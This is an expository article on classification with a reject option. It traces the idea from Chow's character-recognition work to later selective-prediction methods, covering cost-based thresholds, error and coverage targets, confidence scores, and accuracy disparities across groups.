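# Selective Prediction and the Reject Option in Machine Learning

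## What a classifier with a reject option is

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for an image of handwriting, a diagnosis for a scan, or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when its label is little better than a guess. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input, which is called rejection or abstention. Whoever runs the system then deals with that input in some other way, for instance by asking a person or running a slower test. "Classification with a reject option" is the older name for this approach. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses "selective classification" for the same thing. "Selective prediction" also covers systems that output a number or text.

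A classifier with a reject option declines to answer for some inputs to make fewer mistakes. The theory is meant to determine how many inputs it must decline, and which ones.

### Machines that read print

The reject option comes from character recognition. In the 1950s, banks and offices wanted machines that could transfer figures from paper into computers without a typist. In two papers reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs and later at IBM, worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. The first paper, from 1957, describes a machine that reads numerals in magnetic ink. A read head turns the shape of the character into a varying voltage, which a circuit samples at several points. Each possible character has its own channel, which computes a weighted sum of the samples, and the machine selects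 the character whose channel has the highest output.

With perfect printing and noiseless circuits, the correct character's channel always has the highest output. Worn type and electrical noise can make two channels' outputs nearly equal. One simple safeguard Chow describes is to reject the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. Chow expected designers to weight a misreading much more heavily than a rejection, since undetected errors were the most serious and a rejected character is at least known to be unread.

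Early character readers sent their rejects back for a second scan or on to a clerk. The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey *Automatic Character Recognition* mentions several readers under development that displayed the unrecognised character so that an operator could key it in. A 1960s patent, *Reading machine output controller responsive to reject signals*, describes a display that also shows a few characters on either side of the unrecognised one, so that the operator can find the place on the sheet.

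A reading machine could reject a surprisingly large share of documents and still pay for itself. The National Bureau of Standards survey considered an office with 50 keypunch operators earning $4,000 a year each, or $200,000 in total. A $300,000 reader, written off over five years, would cost $60,000 a year, which equals the wages of 15 operators. The office would therefore break even if the machine rejected 70% of documents and the other 35 operators stayed on to type them. The survey suggested halving that rejection rate to 35% for safety. The calculation covers only wages and machinery. It leaves out the cost of misread figures, even though the purpose of rejecting documents is to avoid misreading them.

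Three decades later the Bureau's successor, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored systems by error rate against rejection rate for the First Census OCR Systems Conference, which attracted more than 40 systems. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) analysed the results in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*. The digit test had 58,646 images, and for each image most entrants submitted a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The scorers then rejected answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and computed the error rate among the answers that remained.

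Geist also labelled the first 10,000 digits by eye for comparison with the machines. He put a question mark on about 1.2% of them and misread 0.35% of the rest. At the same rejection rate, the best machine's error rate was more than four times as high.

### Coverage and two kinds of error rate

Write x for an input and y for its true label. The predictor f gives a label f(x) for every input. The selection function g decides whether that label goes out: if g(x) = 1 the system answers f(x), and if g(x) = 0 it rejects. El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as exactly this pair, (f, g). (They also allow values of g between 0 and 1, in which case the system answers with that probability.)

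Coverage, written φ, is the share of inputs that the system answers, or φ = E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over all the inputs the system will meet. To count mistakes one needs a loss ℓ, a number that says how bad it is to answer f(x) when the truth is y. The usual choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other choices can make sense: Chow remarked in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Two averages of the loss are in common use:

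- Selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, the average loss on the answered inputs only.
- Joint error = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)], which with the usual loss is the share of all inputs that are both answered and wrong. It equals selective risk times coverage.

The difference can change how we judge a system. The following example, with invented counts, compares three ways of using a predictor that gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right.

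| Which inputs the system rejects | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 500 picked at random | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| The 500 most doubtful | 490 | 10 | 500 | 50% | 2% | 1% |

Rejecting half of all inputs at random halves the joint error, but the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. Rejecting more inputs can never raise joint error, so a low joint error means little unless coverage is also reported. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, is the measure that matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. However, a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing.

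The last row also shows that sensible rejection discards correct predictions. Of the 500 rejected inputs, the predictor would have got 90 wrong and 410 right. Chow noted in 1970 that rejections seldom reduce errors one for one, because some readings that would have been correct are rejected too.

Older papers use "error rate" for both joint error and selective risk. In the Chow papers that Agrawala reprinted, it means joint error, so correct answers, errors and rejects add up to 100%. At the NIST conference, it meant selective risk. A system that answers half its inputs and has a 1% error rate in Chow's sense would have had a 2% error rate at the conference.

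Both coverage and risk depend on the distribution of future inputs, which is unknown, so people estimate them from a sample. Coverage is easier to estimate because it requires only unlabeled inputs and a count of the rejections, whereas estimating risk directly requires the true labels.

### Predictor, confidence score and threshold

Ideally, g picks out the doubtful inputs using the posterior probability, the true probability of each label given the input. In one of Chow's examples from 1970, two classes are equally common and the classifier receives a single measurement v. In class 1, v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and in class 2, between 0.5 and 2.5. An input below 0.5 must belong to class 1, and an input above 1 must belong to class 2. Between 0.5 and 1, class 1 is twice as dense as class 2, so the posterior probabilities are 2/3 for class 1 and 1/3 for class 2. The best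 label in that range is "class 1", which is wrong one time in three.

The overlap contains 3/8 of all inputs. A classifier that answers every input is wrong on at least 1/8 of them. Rejecting every input in the overlap eliminates the errors but reduces coverage to 5/8.

In this example the posterior is known because Chow specified the distributions. A real system has to use a confidence score κ instead, a number for each input that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The score can be an estimate of the largest posterior probability or a cruder measure, such as the gap between the two best channels in the magnetic-ink reader. A threshold θ turns the score into a decision, with g(x) = 1 if κ(x) is at least θ and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

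A typical system has three parts, the predictor, the confidence score and the threshold, and a good predictor can have a bad confidence score. Among the entries with confidence scores at the NIST conference, OCRSYS had by far the lowest error rate when every digit was answered, about 1.6%. The next best, ATT_1, was above 3%. But the OCRSYS error curve flattened after very few rejections, so its low-confidence answers were hardly worse than the others. On the curves that Geist and Wilkinson fitted to the data, rejecting a tenth of the digits leaves OCRSYS with an error rate of about 1.5% and ATT_1 with about 0.7%. Which system is better depends on whether someone is available to check the rejected digits.

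A score can be good in two different senses. It ranks well if inputs with higher scores are more often right. It is calibrated if its values agree with observed frequencies, so that of all the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. Neither property implies the other. Take two equally common kinds of input, and a predictor that is right on 95% of the first kind and 55% of the second:

- Scores of 0.99 and 0.90 rank the two kinds correctly, but both numbers are too high.
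- A score of 0.75 on every input is calibrated, since 75% of all answers are right, but it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

The first score is enough for a system that must answer half its inputs, because the system can answer the half with the higher scores. That score fails if the system is told to answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 80%, because the system would also answer inputs of the second kind and get 45% of them wrong. Under the same instruction, the second score would make the system reject every input, including those on which it is almost always right.

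The conference tested only ranking, because only the order of the confidences affected the result. Geist and Wilkinson wanted an ideal reader to be calibrated as well. Given an ambiguous image, it should choose the most probable character and report a confidence equal to the probability that this choice is correct, taken over the people who write and read such characters.

### Ambiguity and novelty

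The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty.

Ambiguity in its basic form is the overlap in Chow's example, where inputs with the same measurements belong to different classes, perhaps because a feature that would separate them is missing. More training data does not help, because the uncertainty lies in the relation between x and y. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity cases in which the classes are separable but the chosen type of model cannot draw the boundary, such as a straight line fitted to a curved border. More data does not help in these cases either, though a more flexible model might.

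Novelty means that x is unlike anything in the training data. The survey's examples include readings from a broken sensor, inputs designed to fool the classifier, and gradual drift in the population. The predictor has to extrapolate to such inputs, so although it may still be right, its accuracy on familiar inputs is poor evidence of that.

A test for ambiguity can completely miss novel inputs. If Chow's two flat distributions are replaced with two bell curves of equal width, the posterior of the more likely class is close to one half near the midpoint between their centres and climbs towards 1 as the input moves outwards on either side. An input far to the right, where neither class ever produced an example, therefore gets a posterior of almost exactly 1 for the right-hand class. Because posteriors must sum to one, they show which class fits the input better but not that both fit it very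 badly. The problem did not arise in Chow's setting, where the designer knows every class and its distribution in advance.

Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson proposed a remedy in 1993 called "distance reject". Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) explain in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* that the system first computes the mixture density at x, which measures how common inputs like x are across all classes combined. If the density is below its own threshold, the system rejects x as an outlier. Otherwise, it tests x for ambiguity. Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe the system as assigning an ambiguous input to all the classes and an outlier to none.

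A novelty test compares x with the training inputs, so it can run as a filter in front of any predictor. Ambiguity rejection usually uses the predictor's own output, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that the quality of the rejection then depends heavily on the confidence measure taken from that output.

### Three ways to pose the problem

The threshold θ cannot come from the data alone, because it depends on what the system's owner wants. There are three usual ways of saying so:

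- Fix a cost: price a rejection at c, where a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, and minimise the average cost.
- Fix an error target: allow an error rate of, say, 2%, and answer as many inputs as possible within it.
- Fix a coverage target: decide what share of inputs the system must answer, and make the error on them as small as possible.

In his 1957 paper, Chow started from costs and gave a fixed rejection rate as an alternative. In his 1970 paper, he defined the best rule as the one that rejects least for a given error rate. Agrawala reprinted both papers.

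## Chow's rule: when rejecting costs less than guessing

Suppose the system's owner assigns a loss of c to each rejection and 1 to each wrong answer. Chow's rule then gives the lowest possible average loss by answering when the largest posterior probability exceeds 1 − c and rejecting otherwise. The rule assumes the true posteriors are known, but designers have only estimates. Bad estimates can make both the rule and Chow's related method for measuring errors unreliable.

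### One input at a time

An input x has one of K possible labels. If the system answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 minus the posterior of k. A wrong answer costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, so this probability is also the expected cost of the answer. The label with the largest posterior, p_max(x), therefore has the lowest expected cost, 1 − p_max(x). Rejecting costs c whatever the true label is. Answering has a lower expected cost than rejecting when 1 − p_max(x) < c, or equivalently when p_max(x) > 1 − c. When the two sides are equal, either decision is optimal.

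The answer threshold t is 1 − c. With c = 0.2, an error counts as much as five rejections, and the system answers only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

Choosing the lowest-cost decision for each input x minimizes the average cost of the whole system. The average is the cost at each x weighted by how often x occurs, and a decision at one x has no effect on the cost at any other, so minimizing each term minimizes the average. The best decision doesn't depend on how common x is, so a rare input gets the same decision as a common one with the same posteriors.

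Rejecting is never better than guessing once c reaches (K − 1)/K. The posteriors of the K classes add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the best guess is wrong with probability at most (K − 1)/K on any input. This limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits. When c is 0.6, a two-class system should always guess, while a digit reader should still reject some images.

The argument also holds when some errors are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for a general loss: reject when the expected loss of the answer, given x, is at least c. The system also doesn't need to know the exact posterior. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, posteriors of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. A classifier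 could in principle learn which side of the threshold an input falls on without learning the probability.

### The rejection channel

In a 1957 paper, Chow treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a cost to every combination of true character and decision, and rejection is one of the possible decisions. Chow then derived the recognition system with the lowest expected cost.

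The machine is simplest when all errors cost the same and all rejections cost the same. Each character has a channel that multiplies how common the character is by how likely the measured voltages would be if that character were on the paper. A rejection channel adds these products and multiplies the sum by a constant β between 0 and 1. The machine chooses the channel with the largest output. Dividing every output by the sum turns the character outputs into posteriors and the rejection output into β, so the machine rejects when no posterior reaches β. If a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, then β equals 1 − c.

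Chow also proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. A different rule with that rate must answer some inputs that Chow's rule rejects, and reject an equal share that Chow's rule answers. It has at most a 1 − c chance of being right on each input it adds, while Chow's rule has at least that chance on each input it gives up. The other rule therefore gets no more answers right, and because both rules answer the same share of inputs, it makes at least as many errors. This result is useful to a designer who doesn't know the cost of a rejection but knows how many rejected inputs the clerks can handle.

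### Two overlapping classes

Consider two equally common classes, left and right, and a single measurement x. In each class x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is −1 for the left class and +1 for the right. The ratio of the right class's density to the left's at x is e^(2x), so the posterior probability of the right class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). With c = 0.2, the system should answer "right" when this posterior exceeds 0.8, which requires e^(2x) > 4, or x > 0.693. By symmetry, it should answer "left" when x < −0.693. It rejects everything in between.

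An input from the left class gets the wrong answer if x is above 0.693, which is 1.693 standard deviations from the centre of its class. This happens with probability 0.045. The probability is the same for the other class, so the joint error is 0.045. Coverage is 0.666, so selective risk is 0.045/0.666, or 0.068. The expected cost is 0.045 for the errors plus 0.2 × 0.334 for the rejections, or 0.112. A system that always answers has an error rate, and hence a cost, of 0.159.

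Out of 1,000 inputs, the system rejects 334. If it had answered them, it would have got 221 right and 113 wrong. Rejecting them is still the better choice because each error costs five times as much as a rejection.

The table gives the same calculation for other costs.

| Rejection cost c | Rejects when \|x\| is below | Rejection rate | Joint error | Selective risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
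| 0.5 | never rejects | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.424 | 0.205 | 0.077 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.334 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 0.521 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.070 |

Under Chow's rule, selective risk never exceeds c, because the system answers only inputs whose error probability is at most c. It is usually well below c, since most answered inputs have error probabilities far below that limit.

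The rejection rate depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. Chow's 1970 paper has formulas for two normal classes at any separation. At c = 0.2, they give a rejection rate of 78% when the class centres are one standard deviation apart, 33% at two (the separation used here), and 4% at four.

### Reading the error rate off the rejections

By 1970 engineers were comparing reading machines by plotting errors against rejections, but they had little theory about the shape of these curves. Chow supplied some in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The main result is that the rejection rates alone determine the error rate.

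Under Chow's rule with cost c, the system has rejection rate r(c) and joint error J(c). If the cost rises slightly to c + δ, the system also answers the inputs whose error probability lies between c and c + δ, which it used to reject. If these make up a share Δ of all inputs, they add between cΔ and (c + δ)Δ to the joint error. These bounds converge as δ shrinks, so a small fall in the rejection rate at cost c adds c times that fall to the joint error.

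At c = 0 the system answers only when it is certain, so it makes no errors. Adding up all the small steps from there gives

J(c) = −∫₀ᶜ s dr(s) = ∫₀ᶜ r(s) ds − c · r(c).

The middle expression has a minus sign because r falls as s rises. Integration by parts gives the right-hand expression, which implies that the expected cost, J(c) + c · r(c), is the area under the rejection curve from 0 to c.

The figures in the table match this relation. Between c = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the system rejects another 9.8% of inputs and the joint error falls by 4.4 points, or about 0.45 errors per rejection. Over the next three steps the ratio is about 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and each ratio lies between the values of c at the two ends of its step. The relation also holds when the rejection rate jumps. In Chow's example with two flat distributions, the rejection rate stays at 3/8 until c reaches 1/3, then drops to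 zero. One third of 3/8 is 1/8, which is the error rate of a system that answers everything.

Rejection therefore has diminishing returns. A two-class system would have misclassified almost half of the first inputs it rejects. It would have classified more and more of the later ones correctly, so removing the last few errors takes many rejections. Chow remarked that this agreed with practical experience.

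Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, uses the relation to recover the threshold. Suppose the cost of a rejection is c, but the designer sets the rule for a different cost s. Raising s slightly lets the system answer a few more inputs. Each one avoids the rejection cost c but adds s in expected errors. Raising s therefore lowers the total expected cost as long as s is below c, so the best setting is s = c.

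### Measuring errors without labels

Counting errors, unlike counting rejections, requires the true labels, and Chow called this work extremely costly and time-consuming for the large samples that a serious test needs. The relation gives a cheaper way to estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs, by recording the machine's rejection rate at every threshold and integrating. For a machine that never rejects, the estimate is the average of 1 − p_max(x) over the sample.

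Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell studied this estimate in a 1972 paper, *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, also in Agrawala. They found that, when the true posteriors are known, the estimate is more precise than counting errors on the same number of labelled inputs, because a labelled input adds only a 0 or a 1 to the count, while an unlabelled one contributes its actual probability of error. In the example with two normal classes, their bound implies that 1,000 unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate than 2,400 labelled ones.

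The estimate can be badly wrong if the posteriors are wrong. Suppose the designer of the two-class system gets the centres right but believes the variance is 0.5 when it is 1. The system then computes the posterior of the right class as 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). The boundary is still at zero, so the labels don't change, and without rejection the system is still wrong on 15.9% of inputs. But its posteriors are too close to 0 and 1, so the estimate from unlabelled data is about 8.3%. The unlabelled data can't correct this mistake, because the estimate uses only the system's own error probabilities.

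Fukunaga and Kessell found the same problem in simulations. They generated data from two eight-dimensional normal distributions, with covariance matrices measured on the letters A and B, and estimated the parameters from between 2 and 50 training samples per dimension. They tested each classifier on 2,000 new vectors and repeated the whole procedure 25 times for each sample size. When the classes had the same mean and differed only in covariance, the estimate "drastically underestimates" the classifier's actual errors.

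Chow had proposed a more modest use of the relation that is less affected by this problem. A designer can compute the rejection curve that the assumed distributions predict and compare it with the observed one. If the two disagree, the assumptions are wrong. Fukunaga and Kessell turned this comparison into formal statistical tests. In the example with the wrong variance, the designer would expect an error rate of Φ(−√2), or 7.9%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but would get 8.3% from the unlabelled data. Detecting that gap from the error rate alone would take a large sample, and comparing the whole curve gives a better chance of detecting the wrong variance.

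In a second paper, from 1973, Fukunaga and Kessell did not assume any distributions. For each unlabelled input, they found the two nearest training examples and scored 1/2 if the labels differed and 0 if they agreed. As the training set grows without limit, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve lies between the average score and twice that average. These bounds do not give the error rate of a particular classifier, and the method still needs a large labelled training set.

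### One threshold or several

Wrong posteriors also affect the decisions. With the variance set at 0.5 and c = 0.2, the system rejects only when |x| is below 0.347. Coverage rises to 0.832, the joint error nearly doubles to 0.089, and the expected cost increases from 0.112 to 0.123.

This particular mistake is easy to repair because the false posteriors still rank the inputs correctly. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 16/17, or about 0.94, restores the optimal rule. Dalitz notes that any score can replace the posterior if it always rises and falls with it. The designer then has to find the right threshold from data.

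The repair fails when the estimates are off by different amounts for different classes. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, give an example with two normally distributed classes. Where the classes overlap, the estimated posterior is too high for class 1 and too low for class 2. With a single threshold, the system assigns some inputs to class 1 that it should reject, and rejects some that it should assign to class 2. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

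Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. The system still picks the label with the largest estimated posterior, but compares that posterior with the threshold for that label. In the example, a higher threshold for class 1 and a lower one for class 2 restore the optimal decisions exactly. This works because the estimates still rank the inputs correctly within each predicted class. If a classifier is overconfident on some of its "class 1" inputs and underconfident on others, no threshold for class 1 can correct both errors.

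To choose the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues set a maximum rejection rate and looked for the highest accuracy on the answered inputs (1 minus the selective risk). Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the system rejects nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts between 0.001 and 0.2, and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when no change within the rejection limit improves accuracy, and it may miss the best combination of thresholds.

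They tested the method on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Each pixel had to be assigned to one of five classes (sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots) using six optical and nine radar brightness values. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the 21 most similar training pixels, and a small neural network with 15 hidden units on 5,124 pixels, then tested both on another 5,820. At every rejection rate up to 20%, class-specific thresholds gave the nearest-neighbour classifier higher accuracy than a single threshold, and the results for the network were similar.

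However, Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Setting all five thresholds equal gives a single threshold, so the best set of five can never do worse on those pixels than the best single one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from overfitting to that sample, and a fair measure of it would need new pixels. Regardless of the experiment, a single threshold is optimal for the true posteriors but not necessarily for estimated ones.

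A related method for two-class problems uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier detects against the share of negatives it wrongly labels positive. The designer picks two points on the curve, one for each edge of the rejection region, to minimise the total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which this method did better than Chow's rule on real datasets.

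## Setting the threshold from unequal costs, an error target or a coverage target

So far we have assumed that all errors carry the same loss and that the system's owner knows the loss from a rejection. In practice some errors are far worse than others, and many owners cannot put a number on the loss from a rejection, although they can name a tolerable error rate or the number of cases their staff can check. The best system still answers the inputs with the lowest expected loss and rejects the rest; only the method of finding the cut-off changes. But a single cut-off can give good average performance even when the system does badly on a small group or a rare class.

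### When some errors cost more

The conditional risk R(x) is the expected loss of the system's answer given x. When errors have unequal costs, the system picks the label with the lowest expected loss and, as in Chow's rule, rejects if that loss exceeds the rejection cost c.

Suppose that in a screening test a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a rejection, which sends the patient for a second test, costs 0.5. If the patient has the disease with probability p, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 10p and answering "ill" has an expected cost of 1 − p. "Healthy" has a lower expected cost than rejecting when p is below 0.05, and "ill" does when p is above 0.5. The system should reject when p is between 0.05 and 0.5.

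The system rejects a patient with p = 0.06, who is 94% likely to be healthy, but classifies a patient with p = 0.51 as ill, although almost half of such patients are healthy. No threshold on the largest posterior could produce both decisions, because the rejected patient's largest posterior is 0.94 and the accepted patient's is only 0.51.

Without a reject option, the system would switch from "healthy" to "ill" at p = 1/11, where both answers have an expected cost of about 0.91. Rejecting is therefore worthwhile for some patients if its cost is below 0.91. If both errors had a cost of 1, the limit would be 0.5.

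### Targets instead of costs

*MOBA* (2019), which covers two-class problems with unequal costs, notes that setting the threshold from costs requires knowing the cost of correct answers, of each kind of error and of rejections. The rejection cost is often the hardest to supply. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that it may not have the same units as the loss. In one of their experiments, a program marks facial features on photographs, and the loss is the distance between the marked and true positions. A rejected photograph takes up somebody's time, and there is no obvious way to convert that time into a distance.

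With an error target or a coverage target, the owner doesn't have to specify a rejection cost. Franc and colleagues credit Pietraszek with formulating both approaches in 2005. Bounded improvement maximises coverage while keeping selective risk at or below λ, and bounded abstention minimises selective risk while keeping coverage at or above ω. A hospital whose specialists can review 30 of every 100 scans would set ω = 0.7. With either target, the owner still has to decide how bad one kind of error is compared with another, because selective risk is an average of the losses assigned to them.

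### One rule for all three problems

Pietraszek dealt with two classes and a particular family of rules. Franc and colleagues, in work first released as a 2021 preprint, proved a result for any finite set of labels and any loss. If the true distribution is known, the same kind of system solves the cost problem and both target problems. It combines the Bayes classifier, which gives the label with the lowest expected loss, with a threshold γ on the conditional risk R(x). The system answers when R(x) is below γ, rejects when R(x) is above γ, and answers with a fixed probability when they are equal.

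The proof can treat the predictor and the selection function separately. If a system meets its target, replacing its predictor with the Bayes classifier leaves coverage unchanged and does not increase the expected loss on any answered input, so the new system also meets the target. The remaining step is to choose which inputs to answer.

Chow's argument for a fixed rejection rate extends to a coverage target ω under any loss. The best system answers inputs in order of conditional risk, lowest first, until its coverage reaches ω.

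Selective risk meets an error target λ exactly when R(x) − λ averages zero or less over the answered inputs. Answering an input with R(x) below λ therefore creates slack of λ − R(x), which the system can use to answer inputs with R(x) above λ. Each of those uses up R(x) − λ. Since every answered input adds the same amount to coverage, the system should answer inputs in increasing order of R(x) until it runs out of slack or has answered them all.

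The threshold γ is therefore usually higher than the target λ. In the earlier example with two normal classes, answering whenever the error probability is below 20% gives a selective risk of 6.8% and a coverage of 67%. If a designer with a 6.8% target also set the threshold at 6.8%, coverage would drop to 39% and selective risk to 2.7%, so the system would reject many inputs it could have answered while still meeting the target.

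In the same example, a rejection cost of 0.2, an error target of 6.8% and a coverage target of 67% all lead to the same system, so one problem can be converted into another. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this connection to train classifiers under a limit on the rejection rate, using existing methods that need a rejection cost. To find the cost, the algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier with the cost in the middle of the current range and halves the range, until the rejection rate fits the limit.

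Ties matter when many inputs have the same conditional risk. Suppose half of all inputs have a risk of 0, the other half have a risk of 0.2, and the target is 0.05. Answering only the first half gives a selective risk of 0, which leaves some of the budget unused, and answering everything gives 0.1, which is too high. If the system also answers a share τ of the second half, its selective risk is

(0.5 × τ × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × τ).

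Setting this equal to 0.05 gives τ = 1/3. The system should answer all of the first half and any third of the second, which it can choose at random, for a coverage of 2/3. The matching rejection cost is 0.2, but every value of τ is equally good at that cost, so the cost alone doesn't determine τ. Ties like this are rare when the measurements are continuous.

### The score only has to get the order right

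Franc and colleagues call a function s a proper uncertainty score for a predictor if, for any two inputs x and x′, R(x) < R(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′). An uncertainty score is high where a confidence score κ is low. A proper score can order inputs of equal risk in any way, and it can replace R, just as any score with the right order can replace the posterior in Chow's rule.

Whether a score is proper depends on the loss. With true posteriors, 1 − p_max(x) is proper if all errors cost the same, but it is not proper in the screening example. The patient with p = 0.06 has a conditional risk of 0.6 and the patient with p = 0.51 has a risk of 0.49, but 1 − p_max(x) ranks them in the opposite order.

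*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the same ordering for equal error costs from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, in this case that the prediction is right or that it is wrong. The lemma implies that the best score is the density of x among correct predictions divided by its density among wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is proportional to (1 − R(x))/R(x), so it falls as the conditional risk R(x) rises.

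Franc and colleagues propose two ways to learn an uncertainty score for an existing classifier. The first fits a regression that predicts the classifier's loss on each example. The second minimises a smooth version of a pairwise loss, which counts each example's loss once for every example that the score rates as at least as uncertain. This total is small when the examples with large losses have the highest scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods produce a proper score. On 11 real datasets with logistic regression as the classifier, the pairwise method had the best average rank of the four scores compared, measured by selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. The regression score ranked last, behind the classifier's own largest probability, even though it has the same theoretical guarantee as the pairwise method.

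### What an average can hide

A system can meet an error target on average and still have a high error rate in part of the population. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, some feature usually accompanies a label but doesn't determine it. For instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to predict fluid from the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

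Jones and colleagues trained standard neural networks, divided the test data into groups by label and misleading feature, and raised a single confidence threshold. Average accuracy on the answered inputs improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage gained much less:

- On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
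- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system rejected more.
- On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.

To explain the fall, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Rejection removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on 84% of this group, and rejecting predictions with margins between −1 and 1 raises that to 96%. In a second group with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, accuracy starts at 31% and the same threshold lowers it to 18%, because most of the confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for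 bell curves, and for a wider family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the accuracy without rejection is above 50% and reduces it if that accuracy is below 50%.

Their remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before adding rejection. They trained the networks with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the highest average loss among the groups. With these networks, the worst group's accuracy consistently improved as coverage fell. The method needs a group label for every training example, and such labels are often missing.

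Overconfidence on the worst group explains much of this result, but even a perfect confidence score can leave one class with a high error rate. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical readings and 20 of them are ill. The answer "healthy" is wrong for only 2% of them, so with equal error costs, a model that abstains only when the probability of error exceeds 5% will call them all healthy and misclassify every ill patient.

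Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, study this problem for image datasets with many rare classes. They divide the classes into common and rare ones, the rare classes having at most 20 training images each, and minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the two groups' selective risks. An error in a group then counts in inverse proportion to how many of that group's inputs the system answers. The weights thus depend on the rejection rule itself, and Chow's rule is no longer optimal. If p_k is the posterior of class k, the best rule rejects when

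max_k (p_k / α_k) < Σ_j (1/α_j − μ_j) p_j − c.

Here α_k is proportional to the share of all inputs that belong to class k's group and get an answer, and μ_j is a correction for class j's group. When the system answers, it gives the label with the largest p_k / α_k. If every α is 1 and every μ is 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. In general, the threshold on the right-hand side changes from input to input.

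Their remedy applies this rule to the probabilities from an ordinary trained network. For each candidate set of corrections μ, the algorithm alternates between building the rejection rule and updating each α to match the share of inputs answered. It then keeps the corrections with the lowest balanced error on held-out data. The table shows the area under the curve of balanced error against rejection rate, where lower is better.

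| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, ordinary training | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule, group DRO training | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| New rule, ordinary training | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

Changing the rule after training worked about as well as retraining the network with Jones and colleagues' method, and took much less computation. Chow's rule was still the best for the ordinary error rate, as expected from the theory.

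Another approach gives each class its own error limit. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) sets one threshold per class and lists every label whose predicted probability reaches its threshold. If the list has more than one label, the system rejects the input and shows the list to a human expert. On medical data, the error rate in each class was usually within one percentage point of its limit.

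*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) considers two classes and limits the error rate among the answered inputs of each true class separately. Rava and Gang proved that the rule with the fewest rejections again has two thresholds on the posterior and rejects inputs that fall between them. In the example with two normal classes, a 10% limit for each class requires rejecting at least 19.4% of inputs. With 500 calibration examples per class, their method for choosing the thresholds from data rejected 42.2% on average, because it keeps a safety margin below both limits.

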